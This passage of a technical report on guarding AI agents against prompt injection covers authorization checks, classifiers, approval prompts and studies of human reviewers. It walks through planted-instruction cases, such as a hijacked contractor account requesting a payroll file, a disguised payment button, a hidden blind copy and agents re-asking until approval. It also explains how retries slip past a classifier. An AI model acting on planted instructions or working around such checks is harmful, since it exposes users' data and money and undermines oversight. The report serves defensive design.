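The researchers tested PerMIT on a benchmark of attacks through memory, with an LLM answering the confirmation requests. No attack succeeded with any of the seven main models. Even in the configurations that accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the rest of the design provides much of the protection. The reviewing LLMs rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless requests. Nobody has yet tried attacks that adapt to them.

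The hard case for this approach is an attacker's text that is identical to something the user once typed. PerMIT handles it differently depending on how the value reaches the tool. If the planner passes a reference to untrusted memory, the program always asks for confirmation, even when the hidden text matches a trusted value. If the planner writes the value out itself, the program accepts it when it exactly matches a value the user has typed or confirmed for that tool.

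Suppose the user typed a contractor's address in March to send one drawing. In October, an attacker who has taken over the contractor's account plants a request for the payroll file. PerMIT should keep that request from reaching the planner. But if the planner writes the March address into a call for any other reason, the address passes the check without the user being asked. The match shows only that the user once typed those characters, not that they typed them for this purpose or still want them used.

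Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmation isn't tied to a task, a purpose, a time or the other values in the call. Two values that were each safe when the user confirmed them can therefore be harmful together. A turn-boundary check would also have to find a current instruction that covers this recipient and this file together.

### When one agent gives another a task

A main agent often splits a large job among subagents, each with its own context. The subagent's task arrives where a user's message would normally be, but the main agent wrote it. In the thank-you case, the main agent could respond to the email by telling a subagent to send the file. A checker inside the subagent would find a recent, explicit instruction that covers the action exactly, even though the user never gave it.

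Claude Code's auto mode runs its classifier at both ends of a handover between agents. Anthropic explains that the first check happens when the main agent delegates a task, because the classifier can still recognise the task as the agent's own choice at that point. It can compare the task with the user's messages and block the handover.

A harmless task can also go wrong if the subagent reads a planted instruction while working on it. The classifier therefore reviews everything the subagent did once it finishes. If the classifier finds a problem, the program puts a warning in front of the result, but the main agent still receives the result.

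The return check is weaker because it runs after the subagent has acted, so its warning can't undo an action such as sending an email. The classifier also checks the subagent's calls as they happen, but it judges them against the main agent's message. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for the two handover checks.

A stricter design would send the user's original instruction with the task, in a field that neither agent can edit, and check each high-impact call against it. The main agent could then narrow the task but not add to what the user had authorised. The subagent's report should also keep the labels on the content the subagent read. Otherwise, untrusted text will reach the main agent looking like the subagent's own finding.

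### Tasks that run without the user

A scheduled task starts at a set time, so there is no recent user message to check. The task's text takes the place of the user's message, as it does in a subagent. If the agent created the schedule itself after reading an email, every later run will appear to follow the user's instruction. Creating or changing a scheduled task is therefore a high-impact action and needs its own check while the user is present.

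A standing instruction can replace a recent message if the user gave it explicitly and the program recorded it with its date and limits. The exception in Xu and colleagues' memory rule suits this purpose because a recorded confirmation can name the target and the kind of action and include an expiry date, a maximum amount or a range of permitted values. Their experiments used only a yes-or-no confirmation, so these limits are untested.

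For the weekly timesheet, the record would list the file, payroll's address, the day to send it and an end date. On Friday the program would compare the proposed email with each of these and confirm that the user hasn't withdrawn the instruction. A note the agent wrote about the user's habits could not replace the record, however often the user had sent timesheets before.

The record justifies only what the user could foresee when giving the instruction. If the agent reads an email on Friday that says payroll has a new address, it may not use that address, because nobody has endorsed it. An instruction to pay a monthly bill of up to $200 doesn't cover a $240 bill or a second payment in the same month. It also doesn't authorize the agent to extend the end date or set up another task.

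When a run needs something outside its limits, it has to stop or skip that step. In an ordinary session, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. When it runs without an interface, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process instead.

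## When should an action go to a person?

A turn-boundary check can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to the user. Asking the user makes sense when they know something the program can't verify, such as whether an address belongs to Dana. But every question takes some of the user's attention, and a user who gets too many may stop reading them.

### A rule with four outcomes

The rule below has four inputs: the action's impact, whether a user instruction covers it, the integrity label of each argument that determines its effect (such as a recipient, an amount or a file), and the age of the justification. It has four outcomes, because the program can ask the user either to endorse one piece of data or to approve the whole action. The rule is an illustration assembled from published systems, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The program works down the table and stops at the first row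 that applies.

| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The action is easy to undo and doesn't affect money, private data, access rights or other people | Allow |
| No instruction still in force requests the action or anything it would serve | Refuse, and let the agent find another way |
| An instruction points towards the action but doesn't settle what to do, to whom or with what effect | Ask the user to approve the whole action |
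| An instruction covers the action but is old enough for circumstances to have changed, and the program can't confirm that they haven't | Ask the user to approve the whole action |
| A current instruction covers the action, but an argument that determines its effect is untrusted and no trusted source confirms it | Ask the user to endorse that argument |
| Anything else | Allow |

The system checks whether the user's instruction covers an action before it checks the labels on the action's values, because there is no point in asking the user to endorse an address for an email they never requested. If an action needs approval and contains an untrusted value, one question can settle both, as long as it shows the value and its source.

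In the second row, the system refuses the action instead of asking the user, because a question would show the user the attacker's proposal with a button to accept it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of those are probably for routine commands. A wrong refusal usually does little harm, because a user who wanted the action can ask for it in their next message, which supplies the missing instruction.

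A refusal also doesn't have to end the task. Yan and colleagues point out that blocking an action can do harm, such as leaving a genuine bill unpaid, so PROVISO compares each action with an alternative.

*POLAR* (2026) estimates part of an action's impact by searching for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the action. It refuses the action if it finds no complete sequence or scores the best one too low. On simulated airline tasks, these refusals raised the average reward of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.35 to 0.46. That gain is only about twice its standard error, but it suggests that an agent can still complete its task after a refusal.

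OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so a credential doesn't show that a particular action is authorized.

The next table applies the rule to the three running examples and to the weekly timesheet. Every action in it is high-impact.

| Case | Coverage | Arguments that determine the effect | Age of the justification | Outcome |
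|---|---|---|---|---|
| User says "thanks"; agent proposes to send out a private file | None | Not considered | Not considered | Refuse |
| User asks for the report to go to Dana; her address is only in an email | Full | Report trusted, address untrusted | This turn | Ask the user to endorse the address |
| The same request, but the user's contacts confirm the address | Full | All trusted or confirmed | This turn | Allow |
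| User says "yes" to "Shall I take care of it?" | Partial | Not considered | This turn | Ask the user to approve the exact action |
| User says "yes" to a question that ordinary code wrote from the pending call | Full | User has seen and accepted each one | This turn | Allow |
| Timesheet is due, and payroll's address matches the user's recorded instruction | Full | All trusted | Months old, but still in force and unchanged | Allow |
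| Timesheet is due, and an email gives payroll a new address | Partial | Not considered | Months old | Ask the user to approve the change |

The last row calls for approval instead of endorsement because a new address would change the recorded instruction itself.

A user's "yes" should count as approval for an action only if it answers a question about that action. *POLAR* includes a simple escalation policy that doesn't check this. When an action looks impossible to undo, the program searches the user's recent messages for an affirmative word and approves the action if it finds one. A "yes" to an unrelated question could therefore approve a payment. The policy is only a baseline, and the paper reports comparative results only for the refusal policy.

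### Triggers in current products

Google bases most of its triggers for asking the user on the type of action. Parker writes that Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before it signs in with the user's saved passwords. It also "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential step, and either get permission or have the user complete the step. Ordinary code checks the list of sensitive sites, so that trigger is predictable. Recognising a consequential step on an unfamiliar web page is harder, and Google says it is still improving the agent's accuracy on unclear cases.

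According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user may have to take over from the agent to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent is meant to ask before it sends communications, changes the user's data, submits a web form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. Taking over protects the user more than approving does, because the user sees the real payment page instead of the agent's description of it.

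Google says Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. The user answers before the agent has read any pages for the task, so a "yes" can't cover a payment or message that the agent adds later.

Google's Gemini assistant can ask the user to confirm risky operations. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it finds and asks the user to confirm. The illustrative rule would probably allow this deletion without confirmation, because the user has just requested it. Confirmation is still useful, because the user may have forgotten about one of the events. In Workspace Studio, which runs automated flows, an organisation's administrators can use their console to require approval for high-risk operations.

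These triggers are easy to explain, and planted text can't alter a fixed list of sites. But an action's type doesn't show who wanted it, so a user who asks the agent to send ten messages may have to confirm all ten, even though none is suspicious.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it normally gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says this makes false alarms tolerable because each one usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode still brings in the user. In March 2026, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues with the rest of its work.

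The user can also lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation. To do so, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it leaves out which branch the agent may overwrite. This requirement is similar to the coverage test in the illustrative rule. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes.

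A count of blocked actions measures how the agent is behaving but doesn't show how much damage its next action could do. Suppose an agent under an attacker's influence keeps trying different unauthorised actions, and the classifier misses 17% of them, as it did with overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real misses are probably not independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a check on high-impact actions should allow fewer retries. Chen and colleagues' gate has a limit of two, which is closer to what a turn-boundary check needs.

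The limit of 20 has a different weakness, which is that false positives alone can reach it in a very long session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, this would take about 5,000 reviewed harmless actions, so reaching the limit in such a session may be only weak evidence of an attack.

### A rule for designers

Developers can settle part of the question before an agent runs at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous together:

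- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

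The mail assistant in the thank-you case has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, can access private files and can send messages. Meta uses a similar assistant as its main example and gives three ways to make it comply. The developer can let it read only emails from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no sensitive data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details, Meta suggests that a person confirm every reservation and deposit.

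An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This is meant to stop an attack from exploiting all three properties in turn.

The rule covers a whole session, so an attacker gains nothing by delaying an instruction until the next user message. A new session resets the count only if its context contains no untrusted content, and a memory based on a planted email would be untrusted content.

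The Rule of Two classifies the mail assistant as an agent that needs supervision but doesn't specify which of its actions the user should be asked about. A strict reading would require the user to approve every email to a recipient who isn't already trusted. But the rule also allows another means of validation, which could be a turn-boundary check if it is reliable enough. For now, Meta prefers ordinary software safeguards and human approval, and it is researching whether oversight agents could give some of the approvals. It acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly and that human approval doesn't suit background tasks.

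### Endorsing data instead of approving calls

An agent can plan its work to avoid unnecessary questions if it has the rules that trigger them. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, reads each tool's policy in the tool's description. Before it opens a hidden variable, it also has to list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

The agent can then open the variable in one of two ways. If it asks the user to endorse the content and the user agrees, the program relabels the content as trusted and the context stays trusted. If it doesn't ask, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve later consequential calls one at a time. For a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten consequential tasks, endorsement takes one question instead of ten separate approvals.

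Sometimes the agent can finish a task without asking the user anything. In one recorded run, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for a password-reset link from an email. Prudentia opened the appointments and the email without endorsement because it only had to show the user what they contained.

Kolluri and colleagues thought it better for the user to approve each call that shares private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They therefore did not add a matching way for the user to declare such data safe to share. The same reasoning applies to a turn-boundary check. The user can endorse a value when the doubt is whether that value is right, but should approve the whole action when it would send private data to a new recipient.

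The table shows how many questions each agent would have asked in its successful AgentDojo tasks, and what share of tasks it completed when it could ask unlimited questions. The basic agent asks before every consequential call. Each figure is the average of five benchmark runs.

| Model | Questions: basic | Questions: FIDES | Questions: Prudentia | Completed: basic | Completed: FIDES | Completed: Prudentia |
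|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

The paper's headline 1.9-fold reduction in questions comes from o4-mini. With GPT-5, the number of questions fell by a factor of almost six, and Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without asking any, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. But with GPT-4o, Prudentia asked three times as many questions as FIDES and cost about twice as much per task. It may have completed slightly more tasks, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure. The reduction in questions seems to depend on how well the model plans.

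On WASP, a benchmark of browsing tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia asked no questions and no attacks succeeded. The basic agent averaged between one and four questions per task. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what other people have written. If an agent can work without opening untrusted text, labels can remove the need for any questions.

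No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted the calls that broke the label policy in runs without attacks, and assumed that a user would approve them. For the security results, they assumed that a user would stop any harmful call. An attacker can't prevent a question to the user from appearing, because ordinary code triggers it, but might influence what it shows. Kolluri and colleagues leave designing an interface that resists such manipulation to future work.

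Endorsing a whole document is risky when it may contain a delayed instruction. If the user endorses an email with ten harmless tasks and one planted condition, all of it becomes trusted, and the planted instruction could take effect several turns later without the label policy stopping it. Ten separate approvals would at least have shown the user each action. A turn-boundary check should therefore limit each endorsement to one value and one purpose. A to-do list would then need more approvals, but a user can't reliably judge a long email by skimming it.

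### How many flagged actions are real attacks?

Unauthorised actions are probably rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unauthorised. With the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier, described earlier (0.4% false positives and 17% misses), the check would flag about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions and 8 of the 10 unauthorised ones. Only about one in six flagged actions would be unauthorised.

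If *p* is the proportion of actions that are unauthorised, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The results depend heavily on the assumed number of unauthorised actions, so the next table varies it. The table also shows the classifier's stricter first stage on its own, which has 8.5% false positives and 6.6% misses.

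| Unauthorised actions in 10,000 | Check | Harmless actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both stages | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 1 | First stage alone | 850 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 10 | First stage alone | 849 | 9.3 | 1% |
| 100 | Both stages | 40 | 83 | 68% |
| 100 | First stage alone | 842 | 93 | 10% |

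With 10 unauthorised actions, using the first stage alone would catch about one more of them and flag about 809 more harmless actions. If every flag became a question, this stricter setting would be worthwhile only if preventing one unauthorised action justified nearly 800 interruptions, or about 77 if there were 100 unauthorised actions. No single threshold can therefore suit every agent. A stricter setting is easier to justify for an agent that reads email from strangers all day or makes large payments than for one that works on its owner's files.

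Choosing which actions to check can help more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 actions are high-impact and all 10 unauthorised ones are among them. At the same error rates, the first stage alone would flag about 16 harmless actions and 9 unauthorised ones, so more than a third of its flags would be correct. The actual share would probably be lower, because Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary tool calls, and harmless payments and deletions look more suspicious than most of those.

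The program can also refuse a flagged action before asking the user about it. If the agent then finds another way to do the task, most false alarms never reach the user, so the threshold for refusing can be stricter than the threshold for asking. This works only when there is another way. An agent can often replace a risky command with a safer one, but there is no substitute for sending the report to Dana.

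These calculations show how the quantities relate and don't measure any product's performance. The miss rate may be quite different for planted instructions, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of an agent's actions are unauthorised in everyday use.

### Untrusted influence or missing coverage?

The simplest policy is to ask the user whenever untrusted data has influenced a high-impact action. Ordinary code can apply this policy from the labels without judging what the user meant. This helps because auto mode's classifier made mistakes most often when judging consent. Asking also gives the user a chance to catch a false amount in an action they requested, such as the inflated refund in the Amazon researchers' benchmark.

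However, it leads to many questions. Kolluri and colleagues also tested a basic agent that skipped the question when labels showed that its context was still trusted. This removed only 22% to 34% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with asking before every consequential call. In a long conversation, even this reduction could disappear. All the remaining questions came from runs that completed the user's task without an attack, so a good test of coverage might have removed many of them.

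Asking only when coverage is missing avoids those interruptions. *ToolFence* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and displays instructions to retrieve it and enter it on a confirmation page. These instructions come from an untrusted page, but they serve the user's request. A policy based only on influence would interrupt the login, while one based on coverage would let it continue.

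ToolFence takes this approach. An isolated LLM turns the user's request into a set of permissions covering tools, effects, sources of arguments and the number of uses. Ordinary code allows calls that fit these permissions and denies those that break them, including repeated payments. If a step needs a permission that the first plan left out, another isolated LLM reviews it instead of the user. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points. These results suggest that a program can handle many missing permissions without a person, but they come from a benchmark, and an LLM that grants missing permissions may make the same mistakes about consent as auto mode's classifier.

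However, coverage alone is too weak a test in the recipient case. Under the illustrative rule, the program therefore asks the user when coverage is missing but the user's instructions make the action plausible, or when an unverified value would determine what the action does. It doesn't ask merely because the agent has read an email. This seems the better compromise for most actions, but it depends on the program judging coverage correctly. When a mistake would be severe and permanent, as with a large payment or giving somebody control of an account, a developer has good reason to make the program ask every time. Most people take such actions rarely enough that the extra questions won't be a burden.

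## How well do people review what they are sent?

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions prevents harm only if the person refuses the harmful ones. Anthropic published the largest test of this so far in August 2026, with its announcement about auto mode. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command, and about six in seven approved it.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

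The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding the testers as a second check would have stopped about 5% of what the classifier missed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, five in six approved the command, so the length of the session can't explain most of the failures.

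Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not on what, which may have made them more careful. The task was coding, where a prompt often contains a command that is hard to read at a glance. People may do better with a question about an email or a payment.

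In a second comparison, based on real work, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work.

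### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans are more detailed and less frequent than permission prompts, so the difference may suggest that people review such requests carefully, but it does not prove that they do.

The two rates don't establish that, because neither shows how many harmful items got through. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Many users who reject a plan presumably want the work done another way and haven't noticed any danger. To find out, somebody would have to put the same harmful step in a plan and in a prompt and compare the answers. The contrast does show that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they can see what it intends to do.

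Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

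### What independent studies found

In independent studies, people approve many actions they should refuse, but the rates differ widely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

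Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The approval prompts they saw described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other six actions.

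Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of the rules said "ask", and the group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected, but the design can't separate that effect from the effect of having fewer prompts. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that people don't necessarily read more carefully when a program asks less often.

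Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the approval prompt showed. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

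Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
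| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version that difference could be due to chance. The volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, because they saw a forbidden action every other time. People would probably catch a smaller share of attacks where attacks are rare.

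People notice far less when nobody has asked them to review anything specific. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and take little effort to verify.

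Evidence also suggests that reviewers habituate over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and they left 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, so some of the extra trust could be justified, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

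Research on older software has similar findings. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. They also cite a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, which found that the effect of a browser warning depends strongly on its design. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending them more actions can make an agent less safe. This result comes from a model rather than human reviewers, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

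### Reading the action instead of the agent's summary

A user's approval is meaningful only if they see exactly what will happen, how it relates to their request, and where any doubtful detail came from. They also need this information to be accurate, and an agent that has read planted text can't be relied on for that.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, address this problem for agents that operate a web browser. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends $5,000 to a stranger. A prompt that repeats the label would look correct. Their system instead works as follows:

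1. Before the agent submits a form, ordinary code inspects the button and the form behind it. It reads the destination website, the recipient and the amount from the values the browser is about to send, including values in hidden fields.
2. The code compares these with the user's instruction. It marks the action as high risk if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the task only involved reading.
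3. The browser displays the details on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't alter them. The default choice is to deny.
4. After approval, the code checks the outgoing request again and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Across 293 trials, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and never with the card. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no prompt.

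The test used a simulated reviewer instead of people, and it refused everything the card marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the system identified or stopped every attack in the test, but not how often a person would refuse. The legitimate tasks were also easy to recognise, because the user had named every outside recipient. In the recipient case, the user types only "Dana", so the card would mark even her correct address as high risk, and the simulated reviewer would refuse to send the report. A real user might recognise the address and approve it. To help the user decide, the card would have to identify the email that supplied the address, but the published version only labels such details as coming from the page.

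### Binding the approval to what the user saw

An accurate card is of little use if the agent can change the action afterwards. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, combine two protections. Effect binding ties an approval to one exact action, as commit-time authorization does. Trusted rendering means that code outside the agent's control creates the display from the action itself. Their system puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools:

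1. The gateway turns the proposed call into a standard record that includes the tool, every recipient and every other value.
2. It creates the card from this record and calculates a digest, a short code that in practice changes if any detail of the record changes.
3. The user reads the card on their phone. If they approve, the phone signs a message containing the digest.
4. The gateway carries out the record it stored, once. If the agent sends the call again with different details, the gateway refuses it.

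The last step enforces a simple condition:

digest(call to execute) = digest(call approved)

The card's title lists every recipient, including anyone blind-copied. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and shortens very long values so nobody can push the important part of a message off the screen. The agent's own explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models acting as reviewers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% with the description and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description.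 Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and the rate would have been about 2% without those cases.

The agent's explanation can still cancel the card's benefit. In separate tests based on AgentDojo, a simulated reviewer who believed the explanation let through 54% of attacks with the card, the same as with the agent's description alone. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The language models weren't misled by the explanation, but nobody has tested whether people would be. Leaving it out of the prompt is safer.

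Researchers tested whether approval mechanisms in existing frameworks tie an approval to a specific action. In four of the eight where they could test this, other software could change the action after approval. None of the seven mechanisms they tested for repeated requests limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run. The researchers' own gateway limits these requests, but an agent that kept asking still got a simulated human reviewer to approve a harmful action in 45% to 60% of trials.

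### A prompt for Dana's address

In the recipient case, the user has already decided to send the report, and only the address is in doubt. Here are two ways to ask about the address, with invented details.

| Part of the prompt | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Send the report to Dana? | Is this the right address for Dana? |
| User's request | Not shown | "Send Dana the October report", today at 10:04 |
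| File | The report | october-report.pdf, version 7 |
| Recipient | Dana | dana@northfield.example, outside your organisation |
| Source of the address | Not shown | Email from accounts@northfield.example, read today at 9:40; not in your contacts |
| Choices | Allow; Always allow | Don't send; Enter another address; Use for this message only |

The poor version repeats the user's request, so the user will naturally agree. It leaves out the address, the only thing they could usefully check. The better version is a question about the address and includes its source. Someone who knows Dana may realise that she works for a different company, or that the accounts department has no reason to send out her address.

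Ordinary code should write this prompt too. It should take the source from the provenance record and not quote the email, which could contain a false reason to approve. The sender line should show the actual email address, since anyone can choose a misleading display name. If the user's contacts list another address for Dana, the prompt should show both addresses. Choosing the last option endorses the address for this message only.

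Naming the source doesn't prove that the address is right. An attacker who has taken over Dana's account can write from her real address and ask for the report to go to a new one. If the report is sensitive, the user should phone her before approving.

Nobody has tested this particular prompt on users. The nearest evidence is from Hossain and colleagues' study, which included violations that people could recognise from the action's own details, such as a prohibited recipient. Volunteers who saw the fullest prompt still approved 7 of 40 such violations. This suggests that a good prompt will prevent many mistakes but not all.

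### Is human review worth having?

The 13.6% figure is strong evidence against relying on people to approve a long run of commands. It is weaker evidence about a check in which people get one question a week, along with the source of the doubtful detail, so it does not prove that human review is useless or that a classifier should make every decision.

The evidence for showing people more information is stronger than the evidence for asking them less often. In Hossain and colleagues' study, fuller information was associated with far fewer bad approvals. In Yan's study, asking less often did not by itself make people careful, and Anthropic's testers performed badly even before they had seen many prompts. Frequency still matters, though, because detailed prompts take time to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up.

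The classifier's advantage also depends on what the reviewer has to judge. Anthropic's test used commands that were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer didn't need to know anything about the user's life, as they would to recognise Dana's address. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a program block clear violations and send a person the cases it can't settle, with a statement of what evidence is missing. Their monitor, used as an automatic block, reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120.

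More information doesn't guarantee that people will review well, and they are poor judges of how well they are reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Hossain and colleagues report that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

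An operator therefore can't judge whether an approval prompt works by asking users if they feel in control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. A mail assistant could occasionally show a prompt with a wrong address, and send nothing if the user approves it. This would measure how well people review prompts in their own work, which none of the approval experiments has done. Too many tests would add to users' fatigue, which the tests are meant to detect.
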